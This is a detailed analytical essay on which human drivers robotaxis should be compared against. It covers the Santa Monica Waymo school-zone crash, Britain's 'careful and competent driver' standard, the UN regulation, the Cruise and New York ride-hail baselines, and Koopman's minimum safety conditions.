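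Several early accounts got the speed limit wrong. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, written after a visit to the area, said the car was speeding because the limit in front of the school was 15 mph. The NTSB later placed the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone, so the car was well under the limit when it hit the girl. At 17 mph, it would have left the 15 mph zone only about two seconds before the crash. Newton infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably speeding in that zone. It may have been, but it had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and the NTSB has not said how fast it was going there. Newton also reports that the board found the car had not behaved recklessly, which goes further than the board's preliminary account.

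Two federal investigations followed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), dated 28 January, opened a preliminary evaluation of the system, then running on an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The evaluation covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave around schools, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause. As of 7 September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and named no cause, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) shows that it concerns a different problem.

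### Whether to start the clock earlier

Waymo's comparison begins when the girl came into view. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that it should begin earlier, with how a careful driver would have approached the school. Koopman says that drivers should expect children to step out from between cars at school drop-off time, and that NIEON leaves out whether the car should already have been more cautious. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

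NIEON deliberately leaves out the driver's choice of speed. In each simulation, the model driver takes over at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, because Scanlon and colleagues wanted to isolate the emergency response. In one of the Arizona crashes, the model driver hit the other car harder than the real driver had, because it started at Waymo's speed, which was exactly the speed limit, while the real driver had been going slightly below it.

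The same study shows how much early caution can matter. Of the 36 avoidable crashes in which Waymo's software had to respond to someone else, it prevented 20 by acting before there was an emergency and 12 by reacting to one. This supports Koopman's point that avoiding crashes takes more than quick reactions. The result also favors Waymo, because its software took those early precautions and a comparison with NIEON does not count them.

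A rough calculation shows what a lower speed could have done in Santa Monica. Take Waymo's figure of 14 mph, NIEON's braking, and a response time of 0.63 seconds. Together these imply that the girl appeared about 23 feet ahead of the point of impact. The same attentive human, approaching more slowly, would have hit her at these speeds:

| Approach speed | Attentive human's speed at impact |
|---|---|
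| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | about 9 mph |
| 14 mph | about 4 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time |

Waymo may assume a faster response to pedestrians, but the last row holds for any response time above about 0.4 seconds. So a person with ordinary reactions who had approached at 13 mph would probably have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph.

The Waymo would have gained even more from slowing down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 (15² is 225, while 17² − 6² is 253). If it had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching her. This assumes that she appeared at the same distance and ran the same way. She was also crossing from the car's left and had nearly passed its front, so if the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

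This doesn't prove that a typical human would have been going 13 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that Waymos obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. Someone driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl much harder than NIEON did. Giving NIEON Waymo's speed therefore biases the comparison in Waymo's favor if the right baseline is a careful person, and in the human's favor if it is an average one.

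Drivers' expectations affect how quickly they react as well as how fast they drive. In Engström and colleagues' model, response time is measured from the first surprising evidence, and what counts as surprising depends on what the driver expects. A driver who sees a line of cars outside a school and expects a child to step out would be less surprised when one did, and might already have a foot over the brake. Someone has to set the model driver's expectations before the model can produce a response time, and setting them to an empty road leaves out some of the caution that Koopman is asking for.

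A baseline that included anticipation would be harder to build. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, say that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving, and they propose a framework for scoring both. Scanlon and colleagues also say that a separate model of early caution would be useful. But Performance model 2 shows that anticipating too readily can cause problems, and a driver who went 5 mph everywhere would be safer than any machine driving at normal speeds. Researchers can measure response times by recording people as they brake, but they can't find the right speed past a queue of cars at a school by recording drivers there, because many of them go too fast. The right speed also depends on how much delay the extra safety is worth.

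## The careful and competent driver as a legal standard

British courts already judge human drivers by this standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what a court would expect of a competent and careful driver. Apart from the speed limit, the law sets no speed for passing a queue of cars at a school, so a court decides each case based on what the driver did.

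Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies the same idea to machines. Section 2 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that using these vehicles makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. These are aims for the minister's principles, not tests for each vehicle, but they work as two different human baselines, a good driver and the status quo.

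### Passing one test and failing the other

In the invented example used earlier, attentive drivers crash once per million miles and the average driver 1.45 times. If attentive drivers stand in for careful and competent ones, this is what happens when automated vehicles replace 100 million miles of average human driving:

| Machine's crashes per million miles | Machine miles per human mile replaced | Crashes before | Crashes after | As safe as a careful driver? | Safer roads? |
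|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 145 | 120 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | 145 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 145 | 196 | Yes | No |

The first row shows the machine from the earlier example, which fails the first test and passes the second. The machine in the last row drives better than a careful person, but it adds as much traffic as ride-hailing did in the San Francisco estimate, and crashes rise by about a third.

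A machine could also fail the second test because of other people's crashes. One respondent to the government warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around an overly cautious car. If frustrated drivers crashed while overtaking it, the roads would be less safe, but that wouldn't show that the machine had driven badly.

In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper that contains the draft principles, the government says it expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety overall. That is likely if each mile they drive replaces one driven by an average driver. But the effect depends on which drivers they replace and how much extra driving they cause, and an official can't learn either by examining a car.

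### Why the draft doesn't ask for more

The Act lets the minister set a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers. The draft of 17 June 2026 sets the minimum equal to theirs.

In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, considered three standards for automated vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, and an overall improvement on the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed beyond that, and the commissions recommended that ministers set the standard. The previous government proposed the competent and careful driver, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

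The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarizes 80 responses to a 2025 call for evidence. Some respondents thought the careful and competent standard was too low, because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths or because machines can detect more than people and don't get distracted. One alternative was to require vehicles to be ten times safer than humans. Others thought the standard was realistic and already above that of the average driver.

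The department gives two main reasons for not setting a higher standard. The first is that nobody has defined one, and many of the behaviours respondents suggested for it also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. This isn't very convincing, because the department also found no clear definition of careful and competent driving. A standard such as "ten times safer" may be hard to verify, but it is no vaguer than "careful and competent".

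The second reason is better. New United Nations rules also use the careful and competent driver, so a higher British standard would put extra requirements on companies and probably delay deployment. Whether that delay would cost lives depends on how safe the delayed vehicles are, as in the RAND modelling. The department cites Waymo's low crash rates as evidence that current vehicles can outperform people, but those figures mostly compare Waymo with average drivers, so they don't show how far current vehicles can exceed the standard the department chose.

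### The ten principles

The draft asks self-driving vehicles to do the following:

1. Obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads.
2. Stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events.
3. Predict and detect hazards, and respond to them early.
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions.
5. Behave predictably and signal their intentions.
6. Improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
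7. Interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive themselves only within their design limits.
10. Suit the territory where they will operate.

The third and fourth principles cover what Waymo's attentive-driver model leaves out. In a case like the Santa Monica crash, an official applying them could ask both how quickly the car braked and whether it should have approached the school more slowly.

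The tenth sets out the human baseline in its small print. When a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, the data should come from similar places and circumstances, and should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". National crash rates would not meet this condition, so a company would probably have to use a driver model, or recordings of drivers it had selected for good behaviour.

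A fleet could reduce crashes overall while hitting more cyclists. The second aim of the Act would not rule that out, but the sixth principle addresses it. Checking whether a fleet meets that principle could take years, because crashes with any one group of road users are rare, as the IIHS study found with cyclists.

### Why behaviours and not a number

One respondent to the call for evidence and one participant at a public workshop suggested a numerical standard, such as requiring vehicles to crash a certain percentage less often than humans or to match the safest few per cent of drivers. The department rejected this mainly because the evidence would not exist in time. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, and crash rates only become clear after vehicles have been on the road for a while.

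A small pilot can prove little about safety. Suppose an attentive driver crashes once per million miles, and a company's fleet drives a million miles without a crash. The fleet's true crash rate could still be as high as three per million miles, since about one fleet in 20 with that rate would also drive a million miles without a crash. The company would need about three million crash-free miles to show with the same confidence that its fleet was no worse than the attentive driver. Serious injuries are much rarer than crashes, so a comparison of injury rates would require far more driving.

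The department also has doubts about the human baseline, because crash rates vary between types of road and problems at some police forces have made local crash records less reliable.

Officials can at least observe how an automated vehicle drives before its release. The agency that runs British driving tests, working with the vehicle approval agency, has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, and they intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, but it defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is closer to an expert than to an ordinary sober driver, so a car might pass in one country and fail in the other even though both use the phrase "careful and competent".

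A driving test is also weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. An examiner who watches someone handle a roundabout can assume that the person also knows what a child is. A machine might handle every roundabout well and still be, as one respondent put it, "consistently wrong in certain scenarios". The department would also use simulation, track tests and road trials. These help, but until the vehicles have driven a long way, the department would still be assuming that good behaviour leads to fewer injuries.

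### Yearly monitoring

The yearly monitoring should check that assumption. The Act requires the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet and publish a report every year. Under the draft, the report would cover how consistent the fleet is with the principles and whether it is meeting the two aims.

The department has not settled what to measure. Most respondents who addressed the question wanted crash or casualty statistics, in some cases per mile and broken down by severity and type of road user. Many also wanted to count near misses and traffic offences, which build up faster than injuries. Several companies and industry bodies objected that near misses were neither a useful nor a practical measure. Another respondent pointed out that there is usually no near-miss data on human drivers for comparison.

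To judge whether self-driving vehicles make roads safer, officials have to estimate how people would have travelled without them. To compare the vehicles with careful and competent drivers, officials need a crash rate for those drivers, and one respondent questioned whether anyone could identify such drivers. Officials could instead review each crash and ask whether a careful driver would have avoided it. That would find bad driving, but it would miss the crashes that the vehicles avoided and a careful driver would have had.

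The lack of early data also doesn't justify leaving numbers out of this stage. A minister who can't verify a 50% reduction before release could still set it as a target for the fifth yearly report. The draft sets no outcome target beyond the two aims, so a fleet slightly safer than the status quo and one ten times safer would both meet the second aim.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation. The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. The minister can't authorise vehicles under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the final statement. The department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

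### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a week after the British draft, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international framework for the safety and approval of fully automated driving systems, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026). The framework consists of a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation that also suits countries with different systems, such as the United States.

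The department quotes the UN Regulation as requiring, "as a general concept", safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) shortens this to a "competent human driver". This drops "careful", but a skilled driver can still be reckless. The other main requirement is that a system be free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes both requirements as a central principle of the January draft of the global text. Neither matches the second British aim, because a vehicle could satisfy both even if its arrival increased traffic so much that more people were hurt.

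The new rules are also looser than UN Regulation 157, the earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, which gives numerical driver models as guidance. According to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the competent and careful driver standard, with no approach presumed better than another. It also summarises Britain's own proposal, which would allow both reference drivers and lists of behaviours.

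This flexibility is reasonable when nobody has a well-tested driver model, but it lets companies partly decide how hard their own test is. The gap between the two models in Regulation 157 shows how much that could matter. An approval authority would have to notice when a company had picked a model that was easy to beat. Britain keeps a second check, because a vehicle with UN approval would still need authorisation under the Act.

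The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

### What the public thinks the phrase means

The Department for Transport also paid for research on how people understand the British standard, published as *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. The 84 participants questioned an expert, discussed casualty figures, worked through driving scenarios and completed surveys before and after. The sample was not representative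 of the country.

Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 45% were not sure. Afterwards, 73% thought it was reasonable and 17% were not sure. The share who agreed it could apply to both humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

The increase is hard to interpret because the organisers explained what the phrase was supposed to mean. They showed participants a graph of driving quality with careful and competent driving well above average, as a "golden standard". The researchers say that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it was above average. Without that explanation, views varied widely. One participant thought half of drivers were careful and competent, while others thought only the top 5% were. Most drivers thought the majority of motorists already qualified, but none of the non-drivers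 in Leicester thought so.

The researchers recommend telling the public that the benchmark matches "only the standard of the very best drivers". The draft principles set a lower standard, a comparison with people who are sober, undistracted and law-abiding, which could describe an ordinary driver on a good day. The 73% may therefore have approved of a stricter standard than the government is proposing.

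When participants discussed a road incident, they also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, and they rarely found enough mitigating circumstances to excuse it. If the public judges real crashes the same way, people could think a vehicle fails the legal standard every time it hits someone, even if the vehicle meets that standard.

The department uses the study to support its focus on behaviours, because participants found it easier to describe good driving than to suggest crash statistics. This finding shows how to explain the standard, but it isn't evidence that behaviours predict safety. In the final survey, 35 of the 84 respondents chose independent certification or audits as the evidence of safety people would trust most, 16 chose real-world outcomes such as injury data, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human.

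### Why people ask more of machines

Several respondents to the call for evidence argued that the public will hold machines to a higher standard than people, so matching a good driver won't be enough. Experiments suggest they are right about the public. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging self-driving vehicles and others human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the participants hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

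Those multiples set a much stricter standard than careful and competent driving. In the invented example, a machine that matches the attentive driver is only 1.45 times as safe as the average driver. To be four times as safe as average, it would have to crash 64% less often than the attentive driver. Waymo's injury-crash rate, at 18% of the human average, would meet even the fivefold requirement.

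In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan used three studies with 4,566 participants to investigate why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. They found that people tend to distrust algorithms and tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver still seems to them less safe than driving themselves. The researchers treat both tendencies as biases that could delay a life-saving technology.

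People who believe they are safer than the average driver are not always wrong. A few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people are safer than average. An attentive driver with a lower crash rate can sensibly refuse a machine that crashes 1.2 times per million miles. But too many people count themselves as attentive, and even a driver who texts at the wheel may do so.

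The public's demand therefore seems a weak basis for choosing a particular multiple. The workshops showed that people's answers depend on what they have been told, and their reasons include both mistakes about their own driving and reasonable doubts about a new machine. Someone who wants a car to be five times safer before riding in it can choose not to ride, and the law doesn't need to impose that preference on everyone else.

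Pedestrians have a stronger claim, because they can't opt out of sharing the road. But the argument for using the average driver as the baseline applies to them too, since they are in more danger if a machine safer than the traffic it would replace is kept off the road. Their lack of choice is a better argument for independent checks and for the draft's sixth principle than for a fivefold margin.

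Public opinion could still matter for practical reasons, if it led to the kind of backlash Kalra warned about. The department cites earlier DG Cities work that found raising safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase support. But the same work found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, and Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies may be wrong to base their appeal on safety, so a stricter legal baseline might win over fewer people than its supporters expect.

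## The case for professionals, or for the people replaced

The British standard describes good driving by anyone with a license, but robotaxis do paid work. Some critics therefore want to compare robotaxis with taxi and ride-hail drivers, and they tend to give two reasons together.

One reason to compare an AI system with professionals is that the best people in a trade show what level of safety is achievable, so a machine should reach it too. The other is that a robotaxi mostly takes work from a professional driver, so only a comparison with professionals shows whether crashes will rise or fall. The New York advocacy group Open Plans combined the two arguments in its July 2026 press release *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. It argued that robotaxis would replace professional drivers, and that these drivers were the "more accurate comparison" because they were 14 times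 safer than average. But the drivers' skill matters only to the argument about what is achievable. If robotaxis replace Uber drivers, Uber drivers are the right comparison even if they drive badly.

That argument is stronger for software than for people. A city puts up with mediocre taxi drivers because it can't put its best driver in every cab, but a company can copy one excellent driving program into every car. Still, a person's ability to do something doesn't prove that a machine can do it yet.

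The best drivers are also hard to identify. Suppose every taxi driver in a city crashes once per million miles on average and drives 40,000 miles a year. After ten years, about two-thirds of them would have a clean record by luck alone.

### The ride-hail baseline built for Cruise

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, paid more attention than most to the drivers its cars would replace. In 2023 Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), working with General Motors and Virginia Tech, published a crash rate for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. According to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), they wanted a figure for dense, low-speed city driving. National data couldn't provide one because mileage records don't separate out such streets and crash records omit crashes not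 reported to the police.

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* uses data from 5.6 million miles of driving between 2016 and 2018, on San Francisco streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The data came from two overlapping fleets, a large one that UMTRI monitored and a smaller one that Virginia Tech monitored more precisely. Together they gave a rate of one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles. That is about 20 times the national rate of police-reported crashed vehicles, presumably in large part because the monitoring detected minor collisions that nobody would report.

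Cruise also counted 66 crashes with a "meaningful risk of injury", or 11.8 per million miles, using a 5 mph severity cut-off and including any crash with a pedestrian or cyclist. It then assumed that the ride-hail driver was mainly to blame for half of all crashes, which gave 32.5 per million miles. Cruise said the Virginia Tech data roughly agreed with this assumption.

A more serious weakness of the headline rate is that Cruise, whose cars would be judged against the baseline, developed the statistical model that combined the two fleets' crash counts. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), some of the assumptions behind the combined rate made human ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it was. Another criticism in the paper is that the researchers had a high-confidence rate for a small part of San Francisco but used a different,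 higher one for the whole city. The count of 66 is probably more reliable, since Cruise found no sign that the more severe crashes were missing from either fleet's count.

Cruise wanted the baseline for judging its driverless cars, which had by then completed their first million miles. Human ride-hail drivers would have had about 65 crashes over that distance, 12 of them with a meaningful risk of injury. A million miles is too few to estimate precisely how much a robotaxi fleet reduces crashes of this more serious kind. If the fleet had three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from 25% to 95%.

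Cruise planned to use the baseline in later safety updates and urged other companies to adopt a similar one. But in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company stopped its driverless service. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Zipper, 2026). Further driving therefore never confirmed or refuted Cruise's claim to be safer than ride-hail drivers. The baseline also could not have captured the dragging, because a crash rate counts a collision once, whatever the car does to the victim afterwards.

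### The New York report

Three years later, Open Plans and a Hunter College research program led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, tried the same kind of comparison with public data in a report on robotaxis published on 20 July 2026. New York did not allow driverless service, so the researchers compared Waymo's record in other cities with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

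They found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet. But Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times as high as the fleet's nationally and more than three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area. The second finding made the headlines, and Nessen (2026) reported it for the news site Gothamist in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

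Most of the figures below come from a critical article in the magazine City Journal. The Bay Area count and mileage are inferred from the confidence interval, and the last row is City Journal's own re-estimate.

| Fleet | Fatal or serious crashes | Million miles | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, since 2020 | 3 | 220 | 0.014 | 0.003–0.040 |
| Waymo, Bay Area | 2 | about 67 | 0.030 | 0.004–0.108 |
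| New York for-hire, 2025 | 16 | 1,750 | 0.009 | 0.005–0.015 |
| New York for-hire, re-estimated | about 190 | 1,750 | 0.11 | not given |

The statistical uncertainty alone was reason enough to keep the finding out of the headlines. With three crashes against 16, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 70% lower than the for-hire fleet's to five times as high. The authors acknowledged in the report that they could not rule out a comparable rate, yet their press release called Waymo's severe outcomes "troublingly higher".

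Schwartz made a similar point about Waymo's sample size. He told Streetsblog NYC (2026), a news site that shares a parent company with Open Plans, that Waymo was like a rookie who gets two hits in five at-bats and claims to be a .400 hitter. He added that Waymo's mileage was about a thousandth of a percent of all American driving over the same period. That share matters little because, as Waymo explains on its safety page, the precision of such a comparison depends mainly on how many events the smaller fleet has had and how large the difference is. The analogy is fair for three serious crashes, but not for the roughly 156 injury crashes implied by Waymo's rate, which are enough to show a large difference from the for-hire fleet.

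### Two meanings of "serious"

The finding failed because its figures relied on different definitions of serious injury. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report lists someone as killed or with an "incapacitating" injury. The citywide figure behind the claim that professionals are 14 times safer used a similarly broad category, which includes fractures and concussions, according to City Journal. NYC DOT's *Serious Injury Response, Tracking & Analysis Program (SIRTA) Quarterly Report* (2026) describes how the city derives this category by applying a state formula to police reports. The for-hire figure came from the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which counts only "critical" injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment.

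The totals showed the mismatch. New York's for-hire vehicles had 15 fatal crashes, so a total of 16 fatal or serious crashes would mean that only one crash in 1.75 billion miles seriously injured someone without killing anyone. Across the whole city, vehicles had about 13 fatal or serious crashes for every fatal one. City Journal applied that ratio to the 15 fatal for-hire crashes and estimated about 190 fatal or serious crashes, which would make Waymo's rate 87% lower than the for-hire fleet's instead of 50% higher.

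The same correction removes most of the professionals' advantage. If the for-hire fleet had 190 of these crashes, its drivers were about 1.2 times as safe as the average New York driver, not 14 times. In the original report, Uber and Lyft drivers did slightly worse than other drivers on injury crashes, and yellow cabs did worse still. This doesn't prove that for-hire drivers are less skilled, because they must report more of their crashes and may spend more time on busy streets. But there is little evidence left that they are the experts the critics had in mind.

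### Blame and location

Other critics objected that Waymo had not caused the deaths. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes one of the three crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025. A person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them, and the pile-up reached an empty Waymo waiting at the light. In the other fatal crash, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

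This is a good reason not to write that Waymos "cause" deaths at a higher rate, as some coverage did. It doesn't justify dropping those crashes from the calculation unless someone also reviews the 16 for-hire crashes and drops the ones that other drivers caused. Removing blameless crashes from only one side would unfairly favor Waymo.

Waymo also warned against applying its safety record in one place to another, which is fair because human crash rates differ so much between Phoenix and San Francisco. New York has lower speed limits than most of the country and a far lower rate of traffic deaths, but its streets are crowded with bicycles, buses and double-parked vehicles. Comparing robotaxis in Phoenix with Ubers in Queens partly measures the difference between the two places, which is a problem for any version of the report, including one that favors Waymo.

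### The retraction

After Waymo pointed out the flaws, the authors withdrew the safety analysis, citing "data discrepancies" in the city's crash records and definitions. They published a revised version within weeks. Nessen (2026) reported in September, in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, that the revised analysis found Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury. The second figure matches the reduction implied by City Journal's re-estimate.

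The revision didn't settle whether robotaxis would kill fewer people than New York's professional drivers do. Counting deaths doesn't depend on how "serious" is defined, and the two fleets have about the same rate of fatal crashes, with two in 220 million miles for Waymo and 15 in 1.75 billion for the for-hire fleet. Almost all of the 87% reduction therefore comes from injuries that people survived. Because Waymo had only two fatal crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the professionals' rate to nearly four times that rate.

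Schwartz told Nessen that he expected robotaxis to eventually become clearly safer than professional drivers, and that he had felt completely safe riding in them. On the report's page, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans still recommends requiring companies to compare their robotaxis with professional drivers before they can get a license. Open Plans also claims there that professional drivers are safer than everyday ones, but the recommendation doesn't depend on that claim. If robotaxis are going to replace Uber drivers, a city has good reason to ask how the two compare.

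### The data a taxi baseline needs

Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxis or human ride-hailing could be informative, but says that public data don't yet allow one across a wide range of outcomes. New York's data come close, because the city's taxi commission requires crash reports for the vehicles it licenses. They were good enough to compare injury crashes but not serious ones, which tends to support Waymo's point.

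A reliable baseline would need to define a serious injury the same way for every vehicle. City Journal calls for the taxi commission and the police to agree on a definition. Vital City, a New York policy journal, proposes that robotaxi companies publicly report crashes per mile, using standard severity definitions and noting who was at fault. The human mileage would also have to include empty driving between fares and separate paid work from private trips. An Uber driver may use the same car for the school run, and a crash on that trip shouldn't count toward the crash rate for Uber driving.

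Better records in New York still wouldn't show how a robotaxi drives there. Waymo's pilot had eight cars, each with a human specialist at the wheel, so seven months without a reported collision is very little evidence about a driverless fleet.

### When the robotaxi replaces nobody

Professionals might be the wrong baseline even if we had perfect data on them. Streetsblog NYC (April 2026) reported that experts think robotaxis would be more likely to draw New Yorkers away from public transit. A subway train still runs when one passenger takes a robotaxi instead, so almost all of the robotaxi's crashes would be additional.

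The report's traffic scenario estimated that 2,000 robotaxis would drive 293,800 miles a day in New York, or about 107 million a year. If Waymo's national rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles held there, they would have about 76 injury crashes a year. The report found that human ride-hail drivers drive 1.49 miles per passenger mile, against Waymo's 1.71, so they would cover fewer miles for the same trips. But at the crash rate implied by the revised report, they would still have about 175 injury crashes a year. The city would have about 100 fewer injury crashes a year if the robotaxis replaced human ride-hail drivers, but about 76 more if they replaced no one.

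Vital City wants the first robotaxis to serve neighborhoods far from the subway, where many households have no car and the city's earlier green taxi program largely failed. Some of those passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, so their trips would replace no human driver and any crash would be an additional one. The city would have to decide whether the trips were worth the added risk. It could still use the best taxi drivers as a target for how well the cars should drive.

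A machine can also fall short of a professional and still be safer than the person it replaces. Suppose the invented machine crashes 1.2 times per million miles, an excellent taxi driver 0.8 times, and a newly licensed teenager four times. In a town with no taxis, where the teenager would otherwise drive friends home, the machine would cut crashes by 70%. In a city where it replaced the taxi driver, it would increase them by half. A regulator who compares the machine with the people it replaces could reasonably allow it in the town and refuse it in the city, but one who insists that it match the best practitioner would refuse it in both. The same problem arises in medicine when an AI is compared with a specialist but the patient's real alternative is a junior doctor or a long wait.

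## The case that no human comparison is enough

A robotaxi fleet that crashes less often than human drivers may still have different kinds of crashes. It could kill fewer people in total than the drivers it replaced but more pedestrians, or kill people by running red lights that any sober driver would have stopped for. Critics who raise these possibilities mostly agree that a machine should do at least as well as humans, but they argue that this isn't enough to make it safe, whichever humans it is compared with.

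In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines automated cars replacing every human driver in the US overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject the cars, with good reason, despite the 75% drop in deaths.

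The example shows that people care about more than the total number of deaths, but not that a government should ban the cars, because a ban would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. The example is persuasive largely because the deaths look easy to prevent, since the obvious response is to make the cars stop at red lights.

Robotaxis have made mistakes that are hard to imagine from a competent driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that drove into the back half of an articulated bus because it was tracking only the front half. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Many such incidents don't count toward a crash rate, because a car that stops in front of a fire engine hasn't hit anything. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make all these kinds of mistakes too, so the incidents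 show that crash rates leave out some mistakes, but not that robotaxis make them more often than people do.

### Koopman's conditions

Koopman proposes a list of minimum conditions, all of which a vehicle has to meet. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who used the term "satisficing" for seeking a solution that is good enough in every respect instead of the best by a single measure. For someone in a sealed room, extra air doesn't make up for having no water. In the same way, a company whose vehicles run red lights couldn't offset that by saving more passengers.

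One condition is positive risk balance, measured against comparable human-driven vehicles. The vehicles must be comparable because new equipment can improve a car's safety record even when the software drives badly. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car might do better than the software. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by Goodall of an early automation feature. Its users crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, although the cars' overall record looked much better than the national average.

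Koopman also wants companies to avoid risk hot spots, which are clusters of incidents with something in common, such as driving into floodwater or passing stopped school buses. The industry already uses this idea when it points out that computers don't drive drunk. A related condition is that the cars must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, such as pedestrians or children.

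Another condition rules out negligence, meaning any behavior that could get a human driver's license revoked. Koopman and Widen point out that courts don't excuse a crash because of the driver's good record, so saving 1,000 lives doesn't earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". That is a good argument for holding a company liable for each negligent crash, but it is harder to turn into a condition for release, because every car in a fleet has the same driver. A person who runs one red light every 100,000 miles might well keep their license, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week and runs red lights at the same rate would run 40 a week. Koopman concedes that counting violations across a fleet is complicated.

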